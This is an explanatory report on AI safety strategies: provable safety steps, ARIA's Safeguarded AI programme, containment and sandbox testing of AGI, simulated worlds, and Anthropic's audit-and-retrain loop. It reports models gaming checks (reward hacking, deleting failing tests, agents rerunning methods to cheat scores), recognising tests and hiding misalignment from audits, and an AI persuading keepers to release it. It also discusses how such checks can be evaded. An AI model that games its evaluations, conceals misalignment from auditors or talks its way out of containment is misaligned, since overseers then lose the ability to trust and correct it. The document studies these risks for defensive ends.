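Omohundro's plan proceeds in small steps, but each one requires a mathematical model of the next system and its surroundings, an exact statement of the system's limits, and a proof that it will stay within them. The incremental and theory-first strategies therefore both rely on theory, but they differ in how much theory people need before they build and what it should be about. The memory proof took a few paragraphs of logic and no understanding of how the AI system thinks, whereas theory-first researchers want a mathematical account of the agent itself.

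A proof also gives a safety step an unusually clear test. The builders state the theorem in advance, and the checker either accepts the proof or rejects it, so judging the result involves none of the discretion that NIH's committees had. The builders still choose the theorem, however, and a company in a hurry could prove a weak one.

The more access a system has, the more theory its builders need to prove it safe. If a chemistry system gains control of a laboratory robot, its builders need a model of the chemicals and of the people in the room. If it is allowed to write to customers, they need a model of human behaviour. Omohundro expected that defining limits for uncontrolled settings would probably require help from intelligent systems, and in 2015 he deferred his own proposals for such settings. His plan is therefore most complete for the early systems, which are the least dangerous.

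Dalrymple and colleagues describe how one of these early helpers might work. Developers would train an AI system only on mathematics and computer science, and it could only add facts to the library of a theorem prover, a program for constructing formal proofs. It would learn little about the outside world and have no direct way to affect it. This containment would make the system safe enough to help with the next proof, which would otherwise take too much work to attempt.

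### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and will finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described the programme's original aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. In a call for proposals, ARIA envisaged a secure facility where frontier AI would stay contained while it produced narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. By April 2025 ARIA had chosen nine teams to work on such guarantees, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according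 to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would arrive soon without it. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical uses such as energy networks, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end.

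Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, then replaced Dalrymple as director. Her revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA adds that events have disproved its earlier hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A secure facility for frontier AI offers little protection if equally capable systems are on sale outside it. The programme now aims to make important software and hardware harder to attack, with AI agents writing the proofs.

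The change reverses the order Omohundro wanted, in which proofs would come before more powerful systems. Frontier models arrived without proofs, and ARIA now plans to use them to produce proofs about other software. This can work even when nobody fully trusts the model, as long as its proofs are easy to check. Ammann's thesis still lists as an open question how much the programme can get from AI agents if they are poorly aligned or unreliable.

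Formal proof has so far been very slow. Ammann reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters, 2026) that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. But when an American military research programme built formally verified flight software between 2012 and 2017, including some for a manned helicopter, expert attackers could not break it.

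AI may reduce the work that proofs require. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, which tested off-the-shelf models in three proof languages. The models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in their best language, but only 27% in their worst. They were given the specifications, however, and Ammann calls it "genuinely hard" to get specifications and assumptions right for a real system. AI help with proofs does not remove that difficulty. She also describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite a common compression library and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The choice of theorem still matters, because this one covers files that the library itself compressed but not malformed files from elsewhere.

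ARIA also continues to fund basic theory. It lists more than 20 theory projects, including one on "learning-theoretic AI safety" led by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents. So the same programme supports researchers on both sides of the argument about how much theory must come first.

Its practical results are modest so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It is now developing and testing systems with companies. This work lays the groundwork for a guarantee but doesn't yet demonstrate one. ARIA has also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent red team attacks their work in each cycle, which is sensible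 because a proof may rest on a mistaken assumption. Applications closed on 1 July 2026, so no team could have completed more than one cycle by early October.

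## Containers and simulated worlds for testing general AI

Omohundro wants a proof that a new system is safe before anyone runs it. Developers who cannot produce one have to learn about the system by running it, so they need a safe way to test it. Some researchers have proposed testing it in a secure container. Jacob Cannell, a blogger on AI and neuroscience, has proposed a simulated world whose inhabitants do not know that anything exists outside it.

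### A container for a system of unknown ability

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expected the first AGI to be an experimental system, probably with bugs. They thought it might also come as a surprise, because a design meant for narrower tasks could turn out to be general. A system that understood its situation would probably want to pass its tests, even if it lacked the property the researchers were looking for. Testing is the main way to learn what a system can do and what it wants, so they warned that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves."

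Their container should let researchers run such tests without harm and trust the results. These aims can come apart. If a system cannot reach the outside world but can alter its own test records, it does no damage, but researchers learn nothing reliable about it. The container has to meet six requirements:

- It blocks every input and output that the developers did not intend. This includes the internet, but also any way for the system to store information in one test and find it in the next.
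- The system cannot control its logs or debugging information. A programmer who inspects its state sees the computation that actually took place.
- Automatic checks, called tripwires, shut the system down if something looks wrong. The system can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
- Researchers can repeat a run exactly. With the same inputs and the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, the system does the same thing again.
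- After a test, researchers can restore the hardware to its original condition.
- Experiments that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, cannot exchange information.

Disconnecting a test machine from the network leaves at least three problems unsolved. If researchers cannot repeat a run in which the system did something suspicious, they may never learn whether the behavior was planned or accidental. If they cannot fully reset the machine, each test starts with whatever the last one left behind. And if two copies of the system can communicate during a test, researchers will mistake one result for two.

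The container also has to work if the system is much more intelligent than its builders expected. A bridge engineer knows roughly how heavy the traffic will be and adds a margin, but researchers testing an AI system don't yet know how capable it is, because that is what they are trying to measure. If they design the container for the ability they expect, it is most likely to fail when the system exceeds that ability, which is when they most need it.

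Babcock and colleagues propose defence in depth, with intrusion detectors that alert the developers when one layer fails so that they can stop the system before it gets further. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) recommends combining different kinds of barrier. Babcock and colleagues examined major sandboxing and virtual-machine products and report that researchers had found critical flaws in every one within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of these products could hold a system smarter than a human.

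The container also enforces rules about who may talk to the system, but people have to choose those rules. In informal role-playing experiments, a person playing an AI persuaded others to release the AI even though they had a financial incentive to refuse. Babcock and colleagues conclude that developers should not allow two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence, and that above a still higher level they should treat even its logs with great care.

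All this has a price, and the two papers sort containment by how much it costs developers:

| Level | Cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About that of adopting a software library | Virtual machines, network firewalls |
| Medium | Noticeable losses of speed or convenience | Specialised hardware, independent supervision that staff test with drills |
| Heavy | Severe limits on the system's usefulness | Letting the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions |

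Babcock and colleagues think heavy containment would make anyone who used it fall behind in a competitive field. They expect responsible researchers to accept medium containment once those researchers know they may have a human-level system.

Developers choose a containment level according to how capable they expect the system to be, but the container is supposed to hold even when that expectation is wrong. A team that expects a modest system will choose light containment, the level least likely to hold a surprisingly capable one. The guidelines' partial answer is that light containment only has to work until the team notices it has made a breakthrough. That may be enough if the system's ability grows slowly during training and someone is watching for it. Otherwise, developers would have to choose containment for the most capable system training could plausibly produce, and competition would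 discourage them from paying for it.

The researchers see containment as a temporary setting for developing systems with more durable safety properties. One is value learning, in which a system learns what people value and then promotes it. Another is corrigibility, in which a system helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist their efforts. A system with both would not need a container, but experience with software suggests that developers will not get either right on the first attempt.

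### From requirements to a description others can check

In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, and the list did not explain how to grade a container that met some of them. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a way to describe a test and grade the evidence it produces. The three work at Fujitsu Research of Europe, and they use "sandbox" more broadly than usual, for the whole controlled experiment around an AI system. They write it as

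S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

Suppose a company has a coding agent fix 200 known bugs in its billing software before deciding whether to let the agent work on the live program.

| Part | Meaning | In the coding test |
|---|---|---|
| U | The system under test | One version of the agent, with its instructions and tools |
| E | The model of the environment | A copy of the billing program with invented customers and invoices |
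| B | The boundary | A virtual machine with no network access, where the agent may change only the program's folder |
| C | The inputs and disturbances that the experimenter can control | The choice of bug, the wording of the report, a tool that fails halfway through |
| M | The measurements | A record of every command and file change, and hidden checks on the repaired program |
| I | The means of intervention | A time limit, and an automatic stop if the agent tries to leave its folder |
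| A | The evidence kept afterwards | Logs, repaired files, scores, and the exact versions of the agent and program |
| R | The remaining risk | Flaws in the virtual machine, and conditions the test leaves out, such as live payments and malicious bug reports |

This description includes most of the container's requirements. The boundary covers unintended channels, the interventions include tripwires, and complete evidence lets someone else repeat the run. R adds a requirement to record what the controls do not cover. Singh and colleagues also distinguish two problems that correspond to the container's two aims: harm that escapes the sandbox, and corruption of the evidence inside it, which can make a system look safer than it is.

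Fifteen dimensions of evidence, including observability, reproducibility and containment, make the description measurable. Reviewers grade each dimension as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent for a particular claim, and count it as Absent if there is too little public evidence to judge. A Strong grade for containment requires a tested boundary and means of intervention, so a diagram of the boundary is not enough.

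Suppose the agent repairs 184 of the 200 bugs and never tries to leave its folder. If the records are complete, the company can say that this version of the agent did so on these tasks under these conditions. To conclude anything about the live program, it needs further assumptions, which Singh and colleagues sort into six groups:

- Fidelity: the copy resembles the live program in the ways that matter.
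- Coverage: the 200 bugs include the kinds that cause trouble.
- Observability: the monitors did not miss anything important.
- Containment: the controls limited any harm the agent could do during the test.
- Transfer: behaviour in the test carries over to real work.
- Governance: suitable people reviewed the evidence before making the decision.

Even with all of these in place, a test of 200 tasks leaves considerable uncertainty. If the agent tries to leave its folder on a fraction p of tasks, independently each time, the chance of seeing no attempt in 200 tasks is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 1.5%. An agent with a perfect record could therefore still make about 150 attempts in the next 10,000 tasks, assuming those tasks resemble the ones in the test.

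Singh and colleagues then limit each claim by its weakest necessary support. For a claim D, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument, and e(d) is the grade for dimension d. The strongest grade that the claim can receive is

L(D) = the lowest e(d) among all d in Rel(D).

Let D be the claim that the company can safely give the agent access to the live billing system. Observability and reproducibility may be Strong. Resistance to malicious bug reports is Weak at best, because the test included none. Containment is Absent for this claim, because the company has no evidence that its limits would hold with real accounts. L(D) is therefore Absent. Running 20,000 tasks in the same sandbox would not raise L(D). To raise it, the company would have to test the limits on real accounts, perhaps starting with one that holds very little money.

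The paper gives the same grade in a similar example, where an agent scores well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two public sets of tasks involving simulated websites and tools. The scores support the claim that the agent can complete tasks with those tools, but not that it can use real accounts safely.

The rule only sets an upper limit and does not give a probability of safety. A claim with Strong grades throughout could still be false because of how the parts interact. Singh and colleagues ran no new experiments and assigned the grades in their examples themselves. Someone also has to decide which dimensions are necessary. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a dimension merely because its grade is inconvenient, but a company grading its own product has a motive to do that.

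### Cannell's simulated worlds

The 2017 guidelines suggest letting a system interact only with a virtual environment that contains few clues about the outside world. Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, based an alignment plan on a similar idea, the "simbox" (short for simulation sandbox). The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model, in which agents type commands and read what happens. Later ones would resemble video games such as Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be complete fantasy worlds where human-level agents grow up, cooperate and compete.

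Cannell draws on the history of AI to argue for trial over theory. Researchers made progress on vision, speech and games by agreeing on benchmarks, trying many designs and keeping those that scored well. He thinks they can approach alignment the same way once they have suitable worlds to test it in. He also points out that engineers already use simulations to test cars and nuclear weapons, and that AGI is probably more dangerous than either.

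The comparison with weapons supports simulation less than he suggests. Engineers can rely on a simulated explosion because they understand the physics and have measurements from real ones, but nobody has comparable data on AGI. Vision benchmarks are also easier to score than tests of an agent's motives, because a person can look at a photograph and see whether it contains a cat. An agent may behave kindly because it cares about others or because kindness currently benefits it, and observers may not be able to tell which from its behaviour alone.

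The designs Cannell wants to test borrow loosely from the brain. An agent would begin by seeking empowerment, meaning the ability to influence its future, because this gives it a reason to learn. As it learned, it would model the goals of the agents around it. Its designers would connect those models to the agent's own goals, so that by adulthood it wanted to help others get what they wanted. If this change came too early, the agent might not learn enough about others, and if it came too late, the agent could become powerful and selfish. Cannell therefore expects alignment scores to fluctuate as an agent grows up, and wants many tests at different ages and sizes. He presents this as a sketch, without a working agent.

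He relies mainly on the agents' ignorance to contain them. They would live in low-technology worlds, where magic took the place of engineering, and would have no words for "computer" or "simulation". Information would generally flow out of the simulation but not in. If an agent seemed to offer little benefit for the risk, the simulation might output only a score.

Cannell reasons that ability depends on knowledge as well as on the design of a mind. If Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Pythagoras or Plato, and more likely a farmer. Developers could therefore observe a design's potential without letting it acquire the knowledge that would make it dangerous. Cannell agrees that they would struggle to contain a somewhat superhuman system that had absorbed much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation. He advises them not to try, partly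 because that knowledge would also spoil the test.

Religious belief could also spoil a test of altruism. An agent that believed a god would reward good behaviour after death would have a selfish reason to be good, so its judges could not tell whether it was altruistic. Cannell therefore wants worlds whose inhabitants do not believe that a god judges kindness, and considers designing them harder than keeping the agents from escaping.

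### What would count as a pass

Panels of human judges would score agents in situations where their choices strongly affected others. The judges could also read an agent's thoughts and memories. To evaluate more cases, developers would train narrow AI systems to predict the judges' scores. The agents would not know they were being judged and would never receive the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges.

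The most promising designs would face a final test at full scale, in which one agent would gain supreme power over its world. It could either bring back all the other agents and empower them permanently, sacrificing its own life, or keep power permanently at their expense. Cannell also suggests copying the other agents out of several finished worlds and asking them which one they would like to live in. He aims to match the most altruistic humans rather than achieve perfection.

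Cannell argues that conquering the simulated world would not count as failure, because an aligned agent might do so to stop an unaligned one. The judges should therefore look at what the agent did afterwards. This is sensible, but it means they could not stop a run and fail the agent at its first attempt to seize power. The final choice has a clear right answer, but Cannell does not say how many runs must end well before developers may train the same design on real-world knowledge. Developers would need that number in advance to use the test as a safety step.

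### Testing a procedure or testing a model

A long series of good results could support the claim that a particular trained agent is aligned, or the quite different claim that the training procedure reliably produces aligned agents.

Developers who relied on the claim about the agent would take the one that passed and put it to work in the real world. Its record of good behaviour would cover only how it treated the inhabitants of a fantasy world. It would now meet humans, companies and computers for the first time, and its record would not show that it counted humans among those it should help. It would also have to learn a great deal before it was useful, and the learning might change its goals.

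Cannell mainly wants to test agent designs in simulation. Developers would then train a new agent with the same design on real-world knowledge. A company that needs N training runs to develop its system anyway could do them all in simulation and add one outside, for a total of N + 1. If it needs 20 runs of equal cost, the extra run raises the expense by 5%. This estimate assumes that developers learn as much about building a capable system from training in a fantasy world as they would from ordinary training.

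However, they never run this test on the agent they finally deploy. Even if 30 separate training runs in simulation all produced aligned agents, the procedure could still fail almost 10% of the time, by the calculation used for the coding agent. That figure also treats the real-world run as another draw from the same process, although the new agent learns from entirely different data. NIH certified the particular weakened strains of bacteria that laboratories then used, whereas Cannell's plan is more like certifying a way of weakening bacteria and then applying it to a new species.

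In the discussion of the post, Cannell described an intermediate approach. Once a design had worked in simulation, developers would raise a new agent in a specially built early environment and gradually introduce it to the real world. This would give them evidence about both the procedure and the agent, and they could stop if its behaviour changed. But an agent that learns about the real world is no longer contained by its ignorance of it, so developers would then need the other kind of container.

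A theory of why the design works would strengthen the claim about the procedure, because it would give developers a reason to expect the same result from different data, and they could test it in the simulations. Cannell would welcome such a theory but expects to rely mostly on trial and error, as deep learning researchers have.

### Realism against isolation

The company with the billing program could learn more about live use by giving its agent real customer records, then a working payment account, then internet access, but with each addition the agent's mistakes could do more real harm. Singh and colleagues describe the same problem for robots. A pure simulation may represent the world wrongly. Connecting the software that a robot will use exposes faults that the simulation didn't show, but data may leak through the connection. Tests on real hardware reveal timing problems but can break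 things, and a supervised trial among people can hurt them. At each stage developers have to say which assumption they are testing and which new controls will limit the damage, much as they would for a safety step.

A contained system that knows little about human psychology is less able to manipulate its keepers, but it needs information about what people want in order to learn their values. Babcock and colleagues think some set of information may be enough for developing value learning but not for manipulation. They have not identified such a set, and they expect value learning to make hiding information less effective, so developers will need other protections.

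In *Blog post review* (2022), Peter McCluskey identifies the trade-off between realism and isolation as a main concern with Cannell's simulated worlds. He is fairly confident that researchers could keep an AGI inside a simulation if that were their top priority, but "moderately worried" when they have to balance containment against other goals.

He worries most that developers will not have enough computing power for a realistic world. A simulated village might reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but only a larger society would show how an agent treats outsiders. The agent may be less ambitious than it would be in our world if the simulated one seems to contain few resources. If resources seem vast, it may try to build a planet-sized computer and discover that it cannot.

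Cannell replied that agents would account for most of the computation, and that developers would train many of them in parallel in any case. Video games already generate enormous worlds with little computation by simulating only what the players can see. The physics of his worlds would not support computers, and the agents' minds would not be part of that physics. He saw no reason why testing alignment should need more realism than testing intelligence, but agreed that a test needs enough other agents, of sufficient quality and variety. McCluskey remained sceptical that a population of reasonable size would need so little extra computation.

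Cannell estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 human-level agents at once, but only if the agents share most of their memories and skills. The test would then show how an agent treats agents very similar to itself, which is weak evidence about how it would treat humans. A reader commenting on McCluskey's review objects that the test needs humanlike inhabitants, which nobody can supply. Cannell answers this kind of objection by saying that agents are the human equivalents once they reach human level. Such agents would be as intelligent as humans but would not necessarily want what humans want.

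McCluskey still sees promise in the approach and thinks a more security-minded version might offer a fairly attractive balance of risk and reward. But he expects the approach to fail by default, either because the computing costs make it uncompetitive or because developers release an AGI after too little testing.

### When behaviour changes outside

A design that produces well-behaved agents in every simulated world might still produce a dangerous one in the real world. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes strongly favours sandbox tests before deployment but remains very concerned about this possibility. McCluskey considers a narrower version, in which something about the simulation prevents an AGI from rapidly improving itself, but nothing prevents this outside the simulation. He puts the chance below 1% but thinks anyone who carries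 out the plan should examine the risk further.

Cannell accepts that simulations are not sufficient. He points out that a benchmark did not by itself produce human-level vision, because researchers still had to find a design that worked. He thinks developers can handle the move to the real world by testing in a range of worlds wide enough to cover reality and its near future. In his view, intelligence and altruism do not depend on the details of physics, so a design that works across many different worlds should also work in ours.

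Varying the simulated worlds would help with differences that the designers can include, but every world has to leave out computers, the internet and the existence of the developers to preserve the containment. An agent in the real world will know about all of these, and that knowledge could plausibly change its behaviour. An agent that learns that humans built it and can switch it off is in a situation that no simulated agent has faced. Adding more simulated worlds will not test the effect of this knowledge, and including the knowledge would weaken the containment.

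Cannell argues that developers cannot properly test a system they cannot contain, in reply to people who expect them to train AGI on the internet anyway. Companies did not follow this advice, and today's frontier models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, some of it about AI testing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that these models often recognise tests.

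Developers can instead make a test look like ordinary use. One method replays part of a real conversation, with identifying details removed, and lets a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applied this method to conversations from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared at a level much closer to that of real use than to that of traditional tests.

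Replay eases the trade-off, since the model sees realistic material but its replies reach nobody. But it works best for situations that have already occurred, and the record cannot show how a person would have responded if the model had acted differently. Some dangerous situations are also so rare that the task itself suggests to the model that it is being tested, even in a realistic setting. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says this may be unavoidable for many of the risks it tests for. It adds that the test can still be informative if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use.

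## Anthropic's plan to audit, rewind and retrain

Anthropic's plan is to keep working on the same model, whereas Cannell would try many designs in simulated worlds and keep the ones that behaved well. Developers test the model as they train it, and when a test suggests misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, set out the plan in *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay published in April 2025. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters, so that a badly aimed ball still hits some pins.

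Bowman wrote the plan for early AGI, meaning systems about as able as human experts in at least some important fields. He thought that within a couple of years, companies might have models that could automate much of AI research. Developers would want those models to work on alignment, but a misaligned one could sabotage the research meant to align its successors.

### How the loop works

1. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.
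2. They fine-tune it, which means training it further to be helpful, honest and harmless.
3. At several points along the way they run alignment audits, sets of tests that look for unintended goals or behaviour, using many methods at once.
4. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they make a quick, approximate diagnosis of its cause.
5. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change what seems to have caused the problem and train again.
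6. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If their attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks so hard.
7. They release the model inside and outside the company, keep monitoring it, and return to step 4 if a serious warning sign appears.

The audits include attempts to provoke bad behaviour, prompts that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, and interpretability methods. Bowman considers no single method reliable enough, but he expects about half a dozen, each built to a high standard, to catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in any plausible early AGI. To get past them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or in the internal features that researchers can read. It would also have to tell a real opportunity to cause harm from many staged ones, and do all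 this without being much more intelligent than the people checking it.

To find the cause of a problem, developers might read the logs of reinforcement learning (RL), in which they score a model's attempts at tasks and strengthen the behaviour that scores well. They might also compare saved versions of the model or trace a behaviour to particular training data. They need to understand the problem well enough to fix its cause instead of hiding the first symptom. For instance, when Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Changes to the fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not remove it, and Bowman admits that the released model could be frustrating to code with because it still looked for shortcuts.

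The plan has no fixed pass mark. A warning sign counts if it leads well-informed experts to think the model is less aligned than they expected, or that it has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. Bowman adds that how deeply developers investigate should depend partly on the risks their competitors are taking. A company in a close race could therefore set aside a warning it would otherwise have investigated, which makes the audits too weak a check to serve as a safety step.

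### Four premises and a limit

The plan depends most on detecting dangerous misalignment in time. Bowman thinks some known technique could probably do this if an early AGI is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm.

Bowman needs three more premises to argue that companies should make the plan a top priority. The first is that ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model, which gives companies a reason to audit. The second is that existing training methods can probably produce an aligned model, at least in good conditions, so it is worth trying again after a failure. The third is that alignment theory is not tractable in the short term, because researchers are unlikely to learn soon how to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. Theory-first researchers reject learning by trial in this field. Bowman accepts that his plan largely gives up on "highly-confident,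 principled arguments for safety".

Bowman supports the premise about detection by citing a trial at Anthropic in which several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests did not. He also writes that researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because researchers would not know about misalignment that no test can catch unless it later caused visible harm.

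Bowman expects the plan to start failing once models are substantially superhuman at reasoning, especially about AI safety. Existing training methods may not align such models, so the cycle of auditing and retraining might never end. If a model did pass the audits, that would be weaker evidence that it was aligned, because it could have found a way around them that no human tester would think of. Bowman hopes that by then early AGI systems will be doing much of the safety research. The plan is therefore a way to get trustworthy automated research systems that would have to find a better method for later models.

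### The arithmetic of independent audits

How far developers can trust a model that passes depends on how often training goes wrong and on how often the audits miss it. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model, and m the chance that such a model passes every audit. Assume that aligned models always pass. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

- The model is misaligned and passes, with probability pm.
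- The model is misaligned and fails, with probability p(1 − m), and the developers try again.
- The model is aligned and passes, with probability 1 − p.

Only models that pass are accepted, so the chance that an accepted model is misaligned is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Six mediocre audits can give a good result even when training usually fails, if their misses are independent. Suppose each audit misses 30% of misaligned models. Then m is 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007, and the accepted model is misaligned 0.07% of the time if p is 0.5 and 1.4% of the time if p is 0.95.

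If 5% of misaligned models have some property that gets them past all six audits, and the other 95% face the audits as before, m rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0007, or about 0.051.

| Audits | m | Accepted model misaligned, p = 0.5 | Accepted model misaligned, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent audits | 0.0007 | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| The same six with a shared blind spot of 5% | 0.051 | 4.8% | 49% |

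These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p or m for a frontier model. But they show why the blind spot matters more than the quality of each audit. Four more audits of the same kind would leave the risk at 4.8% and 49%, because models in the blind spot would pass those too.

The blind spot also makes the loop finish sooner. When p is 0.95, developers need about 20 attempts on average with independent audits, but only about 10 with the blind spot, because nearly half of the models that pass are misaligned. Bowman hopes the process will settle after fairly few attempts, but a quick finish could also mean that the audits share a weakness.

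Bowman recommends looking for such weaknesses by having a red team that knows all the audits train a misaligned model to pass them and then take some staged harmful action. If the red team succeeds, the audits need work, but developers learn less if it fails, because the team has tried only a few of the many kinds of misaligned model.

### How retraining can select for models that pass

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that m stays the same. In practice, developers change the training in response to audit findings, and the change may remove the misalignment or only the evidence of it.

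Suppose an audit catches a model deleting the tests that its code fails, and developers penalise this in the next round of training. The model may learn to write working code, or it may learn to disguise faulty code in a way that the audit does not check. It would pass the audit in either case, so developers could not tell from the result which it had learned. If several rounds of retraining made three of the six audits useless, m would rise to 0.3³, or 0.027. An accepted model would then be misaligned 2.6% of the time when p is 0.5 and 34% of the time when p is 0.95.

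Bowman calls this selection pressure. He thinks developers with excellent versions of all the audits might plausibly run the loop thousands of times without weakening them much, but that the pressure could become dangerous within a handful of rounds if they have only two or three audits and some bad luck.

The optimistic end of that range also needs a low p. Bowman partly acknowledges this when he says that the danger depends on how likely misalignment is to begin with. Needing many attempts is itself a bad sign. If only one attempt in 1,000 produced an aligned model, developers would need nearly 600 attempts on average, and the model they accepted would be misaligned about 42% of the time, even if the six audits never weakened. Reducing that to 1% would require an m of about one in 100,000.

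Bowman suggests adding new audits late in the process, since the model's training cannot yet have adapted to them. He also lists findings that should make developers doubt the whole set of audits before they retrain. These include internal evidence that the model is reasoning carefully about how to evade several tests, and misbehavior in a staged scenario when the interpretability methods show nothing wrong.

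Keeping the audits separate from training also helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests and safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. It says that the company's alignment tests generally do not share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with training. This keeps the model from learning the tests directly, but the developers see the results and decide what to change, so they can still select for models that pass.

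### Automated researchers run a similar loop

The premise that existing methods can align a model gained some support in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether AI agents could do the retraining. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could build on one another's results.

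For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method had closed. A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. They combined the results of three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so an agent's method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also held for almost every failure under Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which fits Bowman's view that the variety of the audits matters.

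Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so part of it was probably luck.

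Some agents tried to exploit that luck. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported result. But a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes a noisy audit can also end up relying on a lucky result, without intending to.

The fixes also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the study's check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

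In another experiment, closer to the situation Bowman describes, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Petri was used both as Sonnet 5's optimisation target and to measure the final score, so selection could have inflated this result more than the results on small models.

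The study is good evidence that developers can reduce a failure once they can measure it. It gives much less support to the premise about detection, because all ten failures already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is so new or rare that no one has built a test for it. They did not check whether the fixes would last through extensive RL on other tasks.

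### Models that recognise tests

If a model can recognise an audit and behave well until it is over, all six audits may fail for the same reason. Models have become better at recognising audits. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

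This experiment measured how well models recognise tests when asked, but models also bring up the subject unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models represented test prompts and real ones differently inside their networks. It also describes how an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

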